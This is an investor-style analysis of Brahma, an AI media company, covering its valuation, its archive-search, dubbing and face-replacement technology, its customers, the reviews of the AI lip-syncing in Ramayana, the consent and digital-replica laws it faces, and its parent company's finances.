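A buyer would look first at Brahma's revenue growth, from $45 million to $130 million in two years. Few software companies grow that fast, and fewer still do so without large losses. The $2 billion valuation is 15 times this year's revenue, a lower multiple than investors paid for ElevenLabs, and another year of 76% growth would bring it below nine times revenue.

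Having a few large customers also has advantages. Winning 24 large organisations that pay millions each takes a long time, and a small competitor can't easily do the same. Existing customers can also buy more. For example, a studio that stores its films in Brahma AI Core is an obvious customer for dubbing. According to Zerodha's summary of an ICICI Securities note, the AI business could also give the group customers beyond film.

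Multiples has also presumably seen contracts and accounts that outsiders haven't. A professional investor putting in $100 million would normally check each company's revenue and speak to the largest customers. If Multiples did, it may have found good answers to many of the doubts above before it signed.

### The case against

A skeptic would reply that growth is the least documented part of the business. The only operating company with public turnover figures grew by perhaps 8%, and nearly everything else depends on pro forma figures that Brahma compiled itself. Private investors check such figures, but they also compete for deals, and Multiples was keen to do more in AI.

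Sales in the United States have also been discouraging. Prime Focus disclosed that revenue at the old US arm fell from $13.5 million in 2022-23 to $12.5 million the next year and $10.6 million in 2024-25. The arm sold AI-powered content management to media companies, much the same product that Brahma now plans to sell in the United States with new money and more salespeople. Metaphysic's tools may make the product more attractive, but Brahma has not yet shown that American customers are buying more.

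The price also leaves little room for weaker revenue. If 2026 revenue came to $115 million, but $25 million of that was one-off or came from the group itself, recurring revenue from outside customers would be $90 million, and the $2 billion valuation would be 22 times that. That revenue would still be worth almost $3 billion at ElevenLabs' multiple, but less than $1.3 billion at HeyGen's.

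## How the technology works and how to test it

Some of Brahma's products need much more human labour than others, which affects whether its revenue should be valued at a software company's multiple. Searching a film archive mostly takes computing power, while making a star look forty years younger also takes a team of artists. Brahma has described its products in announcements, patents and a conference talk, but for many details the best available guide is the field's standard methods.

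### Brahma AI Core: from raw footage to delivery

Core, formerly CLEAR, starts working when a broadcaster or studio uploads a recording. A media asset management system usually stores the full-quality master and makes a proxy, a small copy that staff can stream and mark up without moving a huge file.

AI models then describe the footage. In a typical system, one model finds where each shot begins and ends, and others transcribe speech, recognise faces and read text on screen. Prime Focus Technologies' *Searching your media archive shouldn’t have to be a nightmare* (2025) lists emotions and brand placements among the things such tools can tag.

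Prime Focus Technologies (2025) said that its software also "vectorises" footage, meaning that a model turns each scene into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar scenes similar numbers. The software turns a typed query into a vector too and looks for the scenes with the closest vectors.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. For vectors of length one, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.8, 0.6) and a scene is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A scene at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The first scene goes to the top of the list because it points in nearly the same direction as the query, while the second is unrelated.

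Some queries require more than vectors. One of the company's sample queries is for every goal scored in extra time, which requires the match clock as well as the pictures. A language model would typically split that query into a search for goals and a filter on time.

Prime Focus Technologies' *CLEAR® AI Agentic Platform* (2025) describes more than 20 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The agents use over 50 of the company's own models and outside models from Google, OpenAI and others. A central program chooses an agent for each job based on its ability and cost, and can run jobs that last hours, such as analysing a whole season of television.

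Core also controls who sees the footage. Prime Focus Technologies' *PFT secures a patent for its Just-in-Time Watermarking solution within CLEAR* (2021) describes a way to put a visible mark identifying the viewer on a proxy as it streams. Because viewers can see the mark, it may stop them from leaking the film, whereas invisible marks help a studio trace a leak afterwards.

The best-documented example of delivery is the British broadcaster Channel 4. MovieLabs' *Prime Focus Technologies Creates a Channel 4 Cloud Supply Chain* explains that CLEAR takes in the broadcaster's schedules, forecasts what material its suppliers must prepare, sends them work orders and tracks late deliveries. Channel 4 updates the forecast many times a day. Channel 4 would have to rebuild its links with every supplier if it left CLEAR, which probably protects Brahma's revenue better than any single AI feature.

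Files can also carry a record of their origin. Brahma AI says it uses C2PA, an open standard for attaching a signed history to media. Google Cloud (2026) called the record unalterable, which is too strong. The signature reveals changes to the record, but it can't stop someone from copying the picture without the record. Brahma adds an invisible watermark that may survive copying, and a customer can check whether it does by uploading a clip to a few social networks and downloading it again.

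Prime Focus Technologies advertises savings of up to 70% in search time and up to 70% in the cost of analysing content. These are best-case figures, and the company gives no baseline for either. A trial on the customer's own archive would be more useful. If archivists had found 100 scenes of a certain kind by hand, and Core returned 120 scenes, of which 84 were right, its precision would be 70% (84 of 120) and its recall 84% (84 of 100). A marketing team could accept that precision, since staff can skip the wrong clips. A lawyer looking for every appearance of an actor whose contract has expired would worry about the 16 missing scenes.

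### Vaani: dubbing in four steps

Dubbing systems of Vaani's kind generally work like this:

1. A speech recognition model transcribes the dialogue, notes when each word starts and ends, and separates the speakers.
2. A language model translates each line, ideally knowing what happens in the scene and how long the line may be.
3. A voice model speaks the translation in something close to the actor's own voice.
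4. A video model redraws the actor's mouth to match the new speech. This is visual dubbing.

Brahma has published something about each step. Prime Focus Technologies launched agents for transcription and translation in September 2025, including one that corrects missing words and wrong timings. Google Cloud said that Vaani uses Google's text-to-speech software and its Gemini family of general AI models to keep a speaker sounding like the same person across languages. Business Today reports that Vaani also reanimates the speaker's mouth.

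Timing is often the hardest part. If an actor speaks a line in 2 seconds and the translation takes 2.6 seconds to say naturally, someone has to shorten the translation or speed up the speech by 30%. With visual dubbing, the software can instead keep the mouth moving for another 0.6 seconds if the shot lasts that long.

Voice quality depends on which of two methods Brahma uses. Text-to-speech generates the delivery from the written line. Voice conversion starts with a recording of a dubbing actor and changes the sound of the voice while keeping the timing and emotion. Film directors would usually prefer voice conversion, but it requires an actor for every language. Brahma has both methods. Google's software does text-to-speech, and *Neural Performance Toolset* (Plaete, Olivieri-Dancey and colleagues, 2025) describes a module for voice conversion. Brahma does not appear to have said which it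 uses for feature films.

If each of the four steps gets 95% of lines right, and the errors are independent, only 81% of lines come out right at the end. In a film with 1,500 lines, people would have to repair about 280 lines in each language. So the hours staff spend on each finished minute would show whether Vaani is mainly a software product or a service.

NVIDIA, the chip company, also offers media producers the same chain, in a ready-made design that combines speech translation, detection of who is speaking, and AI lip-sync. Brahma's advantage would have to come from doing these steps better, especially the lip-sync.

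### Neural Performance and Atman: replacing a face

Neural Performance came from Metaphysic, and its best-known use is Robert Zemeckis's film *Here*, in which Tom Hanks and Robin Wright appear at many ages. Brahma says the same research underlies Atman.

The first step is to collect pictures of the face. For *Here*, Metaphysic used earlier films, interviews, family photographs and press pictures, according to befores & afters (2024). Metaphysic's Ed Ulbrich told LIVE (2025) that Hanks was relatively easy because so much footage of him exists. A doctor or company executive who wants an Atman would probably need a filming session instead.

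Metaphysic then trains a model on that face. Plaete and colleagues say their tools use custom autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt picture closely matches the original.

In a common face-swapping design, two faces share one encoder but have separate decoders. The shared encoder captures things like expression, gaze and head angle, and each decoder learns to draw one face. Sending a frame of the older actor through the encoder and then through the younger face's decoder produces a young face with the older actor's expression. Metaphysic's design may differ.

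Artists can also edit the list of numbers, which researchers call the latent code. If *z* is the code for a frame and *d* is the direction that widens a smile, then *z* + 0.3*d* gives a slightly wider smile. Plaete and colleagues say directors can use such edits after filming to adjust expressions, retime movements and blend features from several takes.

The last step is to put the new face back into the shot. Compositors, the artists who combine the layers of an image, match the face's colour, blur and film grain to the rest of the picture and fix places where hair or a hand crosses it. Brahma AI (2026) says the system produced about an hour of finished 4K footage for *Here*. That is about 86,400 frames at 24 frames a second.

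Metaphysic also had to train several models for each actor in the film, in which Hanks appears at five ages and Wright at four. Having to repeat the work for every actor and age makes this look more like a visual effects project than a software subscription.

A faster version ran on set. *Time-Traveling VFX*, by Baillie and Plaete, describes a server that ran the main camera's picture through neural networks and sent a younger face to the director's monitor. Zemeckis and the actors could see almost at once whether a performance suited the character's age.

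A real actor supplied the performance in each case. The filmmakers also tried body doubles, but fxguide's *A deep dive into the filmmaking of Here with Kevin Baillie* reports that the doubles didn't work nearly as well as the original actors. *Here* is good evidence that Brahma can change a face while keeping a human performance, but not that it can generate a convincing performance without an actor.

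Brahma has a US patent on the core methods. The matching application, *Latent Space Editing and Neural Animation to Generate Hyperreal Synthetic Faces* (Ume, Plaete and colleagues, 2024), describes training a model partly on video of an actor making mouth sounds, or on a 3D model of the subject's face. Thomas Graham, who was once due to become Brahma's chief executive, is one of the four inventors, but Metaphysic owned the application, so his departure would not deprive Brahma of the patent.

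### What the Emmy was for

*Television Academy and National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences Announce Recipients* (2026) gives the category of Brahma's 2026 Emmy as "AI-Based Face Replacement and Performance-Preserving Post-Production Transformation". It lists visual effects, de-aging, stunt work, identity protection and real-time production as uses, with no mention of dubbing, translation or voices. Business Today, however, described the technology as an AI dubbing system.

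Brahma's announcement may have caused the confusion. In it, the company correctly said the award was for face replacement, but also mentioned lip-sync for *Ramayana* as a recent use of the same technology. The Emmy supports Brahma's claims about Neural Performance, but it is only indirect evidence for the visual part of Vaani and no evidence for the translation or the voices.

Four organisations shared the award: Disney Research, Rising Sun Pictures, Digital Domain and Metaphysic, which the list also identifies as Brahma AI. Brahma stressed that it was the only "AI-native" company among them. For an investor, it matters more that three other organisations had developed technology good enough for the same prize.

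In the Google Cloud announcement, Brahma claims that its technology has won eight Academy Awards for visual effects. This claim needs more caution, because those awards honour the effects in particular films, such as *Interstellar* and *Dune*, and go to the people who led the work. They show that DNEG's artists are excellent, but they are little evidence of the quality of software that Brahma sells to a hospital or a retailer.

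### Interactive digital humans and the delay problem

Brahma has already shown digital humans in finished video. Brahma AI says an Atman of the late Japanese singer Hibari Misora appeared in a television special in January 2026. An interactive version is harder because it has to answer unscripted questions, and no artist can fix the picture before the viewer sees it.

Such a system first has to decide that the person has stopped talking. It then turns the speech into text, may look up facts in the customer's files, and asks a language model for an answer. A voice model speaks the answer while another model animates the face to match. The delays below are illustrative and do not come from Brahma:

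| Step | Delay in milliseconds |
| --- | --- |
| Deciding that the person has finished | 300 |
| Completing the transcript | 100 |
| Looking up the customer's information | 100 |
| Language model produces its first phrase | 350 |
| Voice model produces its first sound | 150 |
| Face model produces its first frames | 100 |
| Network and video compression | 150 |
| Total | 1,250 |

People in conversation typically leave gaps of around 200 milliseconds, so a wait of a second and a quarter is noticeable but tolerable. The largest delays in this example come from the language model and the pause at the start. Cutting the pause to 100 milliseconds would make the digital human feel quicker, but it would also make it interrupt people who stop to think.

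The total delay stays this low only if each step starts before the previous one has finished. Suppose an answer is 60 words long and takes 24 seconds to say. Generating the complete text would take 1.2 seconds, the complete sound 2.4 seconds (at ten times normal speed), and the complete video 12 seconds (at twice normal speed). If each step waited for the one before it, the viewer would wait more than 15 seconds. The drawback of starting early is that the digital human may already be speaking when the language model makes a mistake later in the sentence.

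Advertised response times often cover only part of the chain. Plaete and colleagues report previews in under 100 milliseconds, but a live actor provided the words and expressions, so no language model had to generate an answer. Salivio's *Neuphonic & Rapport launch real-time digital humans* reports a similar figure for a competing product. That figure is shorter than the time this example allows for detecting that someone has stopped talking, so it probably doesn't cover the whole chain. Halving the face model's delay to 50 milliseconds would reduce the total by only 4%.

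A very realistic face can make other faults more obvious. IEEE's *Digital humans* explains that a character that looks more realistic than it behaves tends to weaken people's sense of being with someone, so designers often make characters with limited behaviour look less real. Brahma instead makes film-quality likenesses of actual people, so its language models, gestures and timing have to be very good as well.

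Brahma does not appear to have launched interactive Atmans by early December 2026. Google Cloud said in March that the partnership could deliver them, but in September Mint quoted Narasimhan as saying that Brahma was still "close to launching" them, and no launch announcement seems to have followed. Until there is one, an investor should treat any 2026 revenue from interactive digital humans as coming from trials or custom projects.

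When Brahma offers a demonstration, the visitors should choose the questions. They could ask 100, some in a noisy room, and measure the time from the end of each question to the first sound of the reply. The five slowest replies would matter more than the average, because one long silence can make a patient or shopper give up. The visitors should also interrupt the digital human halfway through an answer to see whether it stops.

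### What "model agnostic" means

The "model agnostic" system that Narasimhan described to Mint would let Brahma or its customers switch between suppliers' AI models. This is not new for Core, since Prime Focus Technologies advertised CLEAR AI as vendor-agnostic in September 2023. The company later said that it compares language models and picks the best one for each task.

Studio seems to depend much more on a single supplier, Google. Google Cloud said in March 2026 that Studio uses Google's Veo as its primary engine for generating video and Gemini for reasoning. Vaani also uses Google's text-to-speech, so Google supplies part of nearly everything new in Studio. Google Cloud also said that all Brahma's workloads are built on its cloud, but ten months earlier Prime Focus Technologies (2025) had announced CLEAR agents running on Amazon's cloud. Brahma may have moved them, or Google's statement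 may have been too broad.

Brahma's dependence on Google affects its profits as well as its technology. If Brahma charges $10 for a minute of video, pays Google $3 and has no other direct costs, its gross margin is 70%. If Google raises its price by half, the margin falls to 55% unless Brahma can charge more. Google can also retire a model version in the middle of a customer's campaign, and the replacement might render the same face slightly differently.

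Being able to switch video models would give Brahma some bargaining power. But switching takes more than changing a line of code, because each model responds differently to instructions and makes different mistakes. The simplest way for Brahma to prove it can switch would be to produce the same ten videos with Veo and a competitor's model, then show the differences in quality, cost and staff time.

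### How to measure quality

Researchers usually judge visual dubbing and talking faces with a few standard measures, each of which can mislead:

| Measure | How it works | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lip-sync score | A neural network turns short clips of sound and mouth movement into vectors and measures the distance between them | A model trained to please that network can score better than real footage |
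| Identity similarity | A face recognition model compares the original and altered faces, often by cosine similarity | Leaving the face unchanged gives a perfect score |
| Viewer preference | People choose between versions without knowing who made them | Easy shots and small screens hide faults |

Testers need to read lip-sync and identity scores together, because a system could get a high identity score by barely moving the mouth, or a high lip-sync score by exaggerating every movement until the actor no longer looked like himself. Neither score reliably reflects teeth that flicker between frames, which viewers notice immediately.

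The main public research on Brahma's own system is the 2025 talk by Plaete and colleagues, who train a separate model for each person, edit its latent code and show the result live. The abstract gives the preview speed but no score for lip-sync, identity or viewer preference. It mentions film work on *Here*, *Alien: Romulus* and *Furiosa*, and live events with Drake and Eminem. Brahma does not appear to have published standard test scores that would allow comparison with other systems.

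Use in major films is still evidence of quality, because a director like Zemeckis can reject any shot that looks wrong and viewers see the result on a large screen. But it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much artists repaired by hand, and Brahma's costs depend on both.

A customer could commission its own test using, say, 40 shots that include side views, beards, shouting, poor light and hands in front of the mouth. Brahma and a cheap general tool would each dub them, and native speakers would compare the two versions without knowing which was which. If 100 viewers each judged one pair and 60 chose Brahma's, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so Brahma's true lead could be close to zero. With 400 viewers, the margin would be about 5 points, and the same 60% would be convincing evidence that viewers prefer Brahma's version.

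The test should also record how many hours artists spend on each minute of dialogue. For a film with 60 minutes of on-screen dialogue, artists paid $50 an hour would cost $60,000 per language if each minute took 20 hours, and $6,000 if it took two. Viewers could vote for Brahma's version in either case, but the company would look much like a software business only at the lower figure.

### Competition from general video models

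When DNEG announced the Metaphysic purchase in February 2025, it reported that Narasimhan expected Brahma to have the industry's leading photorealistic AI video creator. Thirteen months later, Google's Veo was Studio's main video engine. Using Veo probably saved a great deal of money, but it means Brahma no longer relies mainly on its own technology to generate video.

Those laboratories are also moving into face and character work. Google Cloud's *Generative media* offers studios and brands Gemini Omni, a model that can swap characters, change lighting and edit video through conversation. This makes Google a potential competitor to Brahma as well as its supplier and sales partner.

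Smaller companies are competing for the same work. In a launch post on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the makers of lipsync-2 said that it can match anyone's lips to new speech without first training on that person, and that thousands of developers use their tools. If the quality is good enough, customers can skip collecting footage and training a model, the two steps in which Metaphysic's experience helps most.

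Brahma still has several kinds of protection, of unequal strength:

- Film directors need control. They may want one actor's gaze changed in one shot while everything else stays exactly the same, across hundreds of shots and at cinema resolution. General models have tended to be weak at this, and Neural Performance was built for it.
- Large archives of an actor's work make a better likeness possible. But the archives usually belong to studios or to the actors, who could take them to another supplier.
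- Brahma's patent may stop close copies in the United States. Competitors can try other methods, and the three organisations that shared the Emmy evidently have their own.
- Core already holds the footage, transcripts and access rules that dubbing needs, so archive customers can add dubbing without moving their files.

The last of these looks the most durable because it doesn't require Brahma to have the best model. Better general models could even help, since Brahma can resell them through Core and Studio. But competitors can resell them too, so customers would be paying Brahma mainly to organise the work and keep it secure. That could be a good business, but an archive customer who pays a little extra for dubbing is worth less than a customer who pays film prices for technology nobody else has.

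Film-grade quality also matters less outside film. An employee watching a training video on a laptop may not care about a slightly wrong mouth that a cinema audience will notice on a ten-metre screen. General models are therefore likely to become good enough for company videos before they satisfy film directors, and Brahma hopes much of its growth will come from companies outside film.

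## Checking customers, uses and permission to use faces and voices

Two of the three customers that Brahma named in September are outside the film business. Mint lists Warner Bros, the NBA and Mayo Clinic as anchor customers, and Google, Hakuhodo and DNEG as distribution partners. Brahma gave no contract dates, products or amounts for any of the six, so the contracts could be large or very small.

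### Telling a customer from a pilot, a reseller or a sister company

A customer that uses the product regularly renews its contract and has staff who depend on the product. Channel 4, which sends work orders to its suppliers through CLEAR, is a good example.

A pilot is a trial with an end date. The customer often pays little, and only a few people use the product. Brahma's 24 largest customers pay an average of about $4.3 million a year. A hospital that spent $50,000 on a pilot of one digital doctor would pay about 1% of that, but Brahma could truthfully call it a customer too.

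Brahma may earn nothing from an agreement with a reseller until one of the reseller's own customers buys the product. Suppose an advertiser pays $100,000 for a Brahma video and the reseller keeps $30,000. Brahma would normally report $100,000 in revenue if it is responsible for supplying the advertiser and the reseller is only its agent, or $70,000 if the reseller is the customer.

A sister company belongs to the same group and may buy for the group's reasons, so its payments say little about outside demand.

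To tell these apart, an investor would ask for the signed contract, a year of invoices with matching bank receipts, and a record of how often the customer's staff log in. Calling someone who uses the product every week also helps, because the executive who approved the purchase may not know whether anyone uses it.

### What the six organisations have confirmed

| Name | Role, according to Brahma | Public confirmation from the other party | What is in use, and since when |
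| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warner Bros | Customer | None apparent | Not disclosed |
| NBA | Customer | None apparent | Not disclosed |
| Mayo Clinic | Customer | None apparent | Not disclosed; possibly digital doctors in development |
| Google | Distribution partner | Yes, in March 2026 | Brahma uses Google's cloud and models; joint sales not confirmed |
| Hakuhodo | Distribution partner | None apparent | Not disclosed |
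| DNEG | Distribution partner | Yes, but it is Brahma's largest shareholder | Lip-sync for *Ramayana*, released in November 2026 |

Large organisations often forbid suppliers to publicise their work, so a customer may be real even if nothing public confirms it. Multiples could presumably speak to the customers before it invested, but outsiders have less evidence.

Of the three customers, Warner Bros has the strongest evidence behind it, because the broker ICICI Securities separately listed it among the Prime Focus group's recurring customers. But the group also sells visual effects, and Warner Bros released *Furiosa*, one of the films Metaphysic worked on. Warner Bros may therefore be paying for work on individual films, a subscription to Core, or both.

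The best clue to what Brahma does for Mayo Clinic comes from Renuka Ramnath of Multiples, who told Mint that Brahma's work extends to "developing digital twins for physicians". That sounds like a project still under way. The NBA has a large archive that would suit Core, but Brahma hasn't said which product the league uses.

Hakuhodo is a Japanese advertising group that could sell digital humans to its clients. It isn't clear whether Hakuhodo was involved in the Hibari Misora television special.

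DNEG can usefully introduce Brahma to film studios, but its support shouldn't count as independent, because the trade magazine Broadcast still described Brahma as a division of DNEG Group in March 2026.

### The Google Cloud partnership

On 10 March 2026, Google Cloud and Brahma announced a multi-year partnership to develop interactive digital humans. Google provides the AI models and computing, and Brahma provides its software and digital likenesses.

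The arrangement the companies described makes Brahma a customer of Google, so the only certain payments are from Brahma to Google. Google did not announce that it would buy anything from Brahma, invest in it or bring it a minimum amount of business.

The two sides also described the sales effort differently. Google Cloud said the companies would "explore" selling together. In Prime Focus's version, Narasimhan said they were already jointly bringing technology to customers. Google's wording is safer to rely on because its salespeople would have to do much of the work.

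Google Cloud gave examples of possible uses in healthcare, media and advertising, sports, and retail. A hospital could use a likeness of a patient's own doctor to explain a procedure in the patient's language at any hour, and an athlete's likeness could talk to fans. The announcement didn't name any customers doing these things. Six months later Brahma named a hospital group, a sports league and a film studio as customers. They may have signed during those six months, or they may already have been using older products. The contract dates would show which, and a list of sales that began with an introduction from Google would show how much the partnership has earned.

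### *Ramayana* as a test case

Anyone who sees *Ramayana: Part 1*, which opened on 5 November 2026, can judge Brahma's dubbing, but Brahma did this work for its own group. Hindustan Times' *Ramayana international reviews hail dazzling visuals* lists the producers as Malhotra's Prime Focus Studios, working with DNEG and Monster Mind Creations, the actor Yash's company. Malhotra therefore had a say in both buying and selling the dubbing.

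Fuster (2026), in *Sony Sets 'Ramayana' for November Global Release*, reported that Sony Pictures, the outsider here, would distribute the film outside India. Sony's willingness to release the English dub in cinemas is some evidence of its quality, but there is no sign that Sony has bought anything from Brahma.

The number of languages has been hard to pin down:

- In May 2025 Malhotra spoke of lip-synced versions in English, Spanish and Japanese, according to Republic World's *At WAVES, Ramayana Makers Talk About Overcoming Language Barriers With AI* (2025).
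- In September 2026 Business Today reported a plan for nearly 50 languages.
- On 12 October an unnamed trade source said the film had dubs in nearly 40 languages and that a full list would follow in a week or two. CINA Radio's *Ramayana to release in nearly 40 languages worldwide* (2026) carried the story.
- On the eve of the release, CinemaBlend's *Ramayana Has Been Under Fire For Its Use Of AI* also gave the figure as 40.

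The promised list does not appear to have followed. Reports identify seven languages: Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam for India, English for the international release, and Portuguese, which Asianet Newsable's *Ramayana In English! Ranbir Kapoor-Yash's Magnum Opus Hailed By International Fans* (2026) mentions. There are probably more. The film reached Italy on 19 November, according to Sky TG24's *Ramayana, trama e cast del film indiano in testa al box office* (2026), and Peru and Argentina a week later, but a film can open in a country with subtitles only. Oliveira's *O filme indiano Ramayana* (2026) described a subtitled trailer even for Brazil.

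A dub also may not involve Brahma, because a studio can record new voices without changing the actors' lip movements. The film-makers have clearly described Brahma's part only for the English version. Even for that version, HeadTopics' *Ramayana*, a text based on AFP reporting, refers to "traditional lip syncing techniques". But the director, Nitesh Tiwari, who is a better source, said that AI changed the lip movements. For every other language, an investor should ask whether Brahma altered the picture, how many minutes it altered, and what it charged.

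### How much of the dubbing was human work

Mint's *Ramayana movie* (2026) names Vaani as the tool used for the English version. Vaani can generate voices, but Tiwari said human artists performed all the voices. Eastern Eye reported that the lead actors recorded their own English dialogue.

The Indian Express' *Ramayana AI row* quotes Malhotra's account of the process. Voice actors first performed the lines. Then a "human driver", chosen to resemble the actor on screen, supplied the mouth movements, which Brahma's software stitched into the original actor's face. CinemaBlend reported that the writers had also adapted the script to each language.

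The film is therefore evidence for Brahma's face replacement but not for its synthetic voices. The method also looks expensive to repeat. If 20 roles each needed a voice actor and a driver in 40 languages, the producers would have to fill 1,600 jobs. One person could fill several, but the work would still grow with every language, as in a service business.

### What reviewers said of the dubbing

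Many viewers liked the English trailer in August. Gulf News' *Ranbir Kapoor’s Ramayana English trailer* reported that the lips matched the words so closely that some people suspected the voices were synthetic too. Other viewers found the delivery flat or wanted native English speakers.

Critics who saw the whole film were more negative. IGN's reviewer gave it four out of ten and complained of "awkward AI lip-syncing", Hindustan Times reported. According to Mint's *Ramayana Movie*, IndieWire said the lip-syncing made the English performances stilted, with "exaggerated lip movements". IndieWire also disliked the English dialogue and the sound mixing, which better lip-syncing would not fix.

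The lip-sync also drew praise from a reviewer whose post appears in BD News Times' *Ramayana Movie Review, Release LIVE Updates* (2026), who called it the first of its kind and "too good". Hindustan Times' *Ramayana Part 1 review* gave the film four stars and mentioned only minor problems with the AI dubbing.

Abrams (2026), in *Ramayana review*, doubted that the film-makers had used AI only for lip-syncing, citing inexpressive faces and robotic movements. But he gives the running time as 195 minutes, roughly the length of the Hindi version, so he may have watched that version and been describing ordinary visual effects.

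Western viewers quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Why watch Bollywood without the songs'* mostly preferred the Hindi version with subtitles, but the English version was half an hour shorter and lacked several musical sequences, so their preference isn't a fair test of the dubbing. Showing people the same English scene with and without the altered lips would be fairer. Comparing ticket sales for each version in the same cinemas would also help.

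The reviews suggest that the technology is good enough for a wide release but that critics still notice it. Some critics also cancelled plans to attend the premiere because they believed the voices were artificial, according to Infobae's *‘Ramayana’, la película más cara de la India, llegó a los cines* (2026).

### Whose permission the products need

One line of dialogue made this way can involve three performers: the actor on screen, the voice actor, and the driver whose mouth movements the software uses. A producer may own the footage without having the right to make the actor appear to speak new words. A digital human needs wider permission, since it can be made to say things the person it depicts never said.

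The Indian Express reports that the Hollywood unions want companies to get performers' consent and pay them whenever they clone their voices, and to pay them again when a dubbed work is rerun. In Britain, where DNEG is based, members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in a December 2025 indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning on set unless they got protection against misuse by AI.

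The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won some of this in its 2023 film and television contract. Producers had to get a performer's consent to use a digital replica, a realistic computer-made copy of a face or voice. If a replica made during a production did scenes in the performer's place, producers had to pay the performer for the days the scenes would have taken. But the contract let producers adjust an actor's lips, face or voice for a foreign-language version without asking again. That exception helps Brahma with dubbing but not with digital humans. The contract ran until June 2026, so a studio should check the current one for the same clause.

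### Rules in the United States

There is no general federal law on digital replicas. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people control over copies of their voice and likeness, does not appear to have passed by early December 2026. Brahma and its customers therefore have to follow state laws:

- California and New York have had similar contract rules since January 2025. A term allowing a replica to do work that the performer would have done in person can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union.
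- California also generally requires permission from a dead performer's estate before a producer puts a replica of that person in a film or recording.
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices as well as faces. It can make a software supplier liable if the main purpose of its tool is to produce unauthorised copies. Brahma's tools have many lawful uses, so the greater risk probably lies in individual jobs.

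California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. It requires companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the output. Brahma is probably too small to be covered directly. But a covered supplier must require companies that license its model to keep the marking in place, so the rule could apply to Studio through Google's Veo.

### Rules in the European Union and India

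Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark synthetic audio and video so that software can detect it, and to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Under an amendment agreed in May 2026, generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Brahma would normally be the provider of tools it sells under its own name, even if they rely heavily on Google's models.

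Brahma's customers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which include realistic altered footage of real people. If the work is evidently creative or fictional, they can disclose this without spoiling it, such as with a line in the credits. Hospitals and retailers don't have this allowance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $130 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million.

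The EU's data protection law also applies to recognisable faces and voices. If a customer relies on a person's consent, that person can withdraw it at any time.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let users create realistic synthetic media must label it and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent record of its origin. Large social networks must ask users to declare such material. The rules exempt translation only if it doesn't alter a material part of the original. Changing an actor's mouth movements to match a dub may count as such an alteration, so a distributor posting a dubbed trailer online would be wise to label it.

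India has no single law on digital replicas. Its courts have used personality rights to stop unauthorised AI copies, in cases brought by the actor Anil Kapoor and the singer Arijit Singh. Copyright law also lets performers object to distortions that harm their reputation, so film contracts in India should explicitly mention any changes to a performer's lips.

### How a provenance record works

C2PA, the standard Brahma uses, can help its customers meet the marking rules. A typical record works like this:

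1. The software writes a manifest, a list of facts such as which tool made the clip and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code based on the file's contents, and adds it to the manifest. Changing even one frame would produce a different hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the company.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the file since the signing.

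An editor who changes the clip legitimately can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. If a website removes the manifest, an invisible watermark like Brahma's can still point to a copy in a database. Google Cloud described Brahma's watermark as capturing a clip's whole history, but such watermarks usually hold only a short code, so the history has to be stored somewhere else. The customer should ask who will keep it if Brahma closes.

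A valid signature doesn't show that the person in the video agreed to appear. If someone uploaded a stolen recording and Brahma's software accepted it, the resulting video could still have a valid signature.

### What Brahma promises about consent

In the Google Cloud announcement, Brahma said that people fully own and control the data behind their digital humans and decide how and where customers use their likeness. It also said it builds consent controls into every stage. Narasimhan told Prime Focus Brahma had designed its system around ethics, security and "digital identity governance" from the start.

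These are the right promises, but Brahma does not appear to have explained how it keeps them. For example, a doctor might let a hospital make her digital likeness and then take a job elsewhere. Besides deleting her consent form, the hospital would have to stop the interactive version, deal with videos already online and decide what happens to the model trained on her face. Brahma's promise of ownership seems to mean that she could demand the model's deletion even if the hospital had paid for it.

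The claim is harder to apply to film. For *Here*, Metaphysic trained its models partly on Tom Hanks's earlier films, and studios generally own that footage. "Ownership" may therefore cover only material that a person supplies directly.

A customer could test the controls with a volunteer who agrees to appear in two languages on one website. Staff would then request a third language, try to publish on another website, and withdraw the volunteer's consent. The system should refuse the first two requests and record who made them. The customer would also time how long staff could still use the likeness after the withdrawal.

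The contract should also specify who pays if consent turns out to be invalid. Customers will want Brahma to cover their losses, and a single claim from a well-known performer could cost more than Brahma earned from the job.

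## Checking the finances and legal position of the parent company

Prime Focus's finances matter to anyone buying Brahma shares because the two companies will stay closely tied after the deal. Prime Focus is Brahma's largest economic owner through DNEG, so if it needed cash, it might have to sell a lot of Brahma shares. Brahma AI describes DNEG in its press release as a distribution partner and a source of its technology. Prime Focus has also lent money to Brahma's Indian company.

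### A better quarter and a weaker half-year

NDTV Profit reported these group results, which still include Brahma:

| Rs crore | Quarter to Sept 2025 | Quarter to Sept 2026 | Half-year to Sept 2025 | Half-year to Sept 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1,043 | 1,410 | 2,020 | 2,666 |
| Finance costs | 120 | 119 | 234 | 246 |
| Profit before exceptional items and tax | 6 | 90 | 170 | 124 |
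| Net profit | 4 | 58 | 115 | 12 |
| Cash flow from operations | | | 259 | −6 |

In the September quarter, revenue grew 35% while expenses grew 27%. Mint attributed the improvement partly to strong demand for visual effects.

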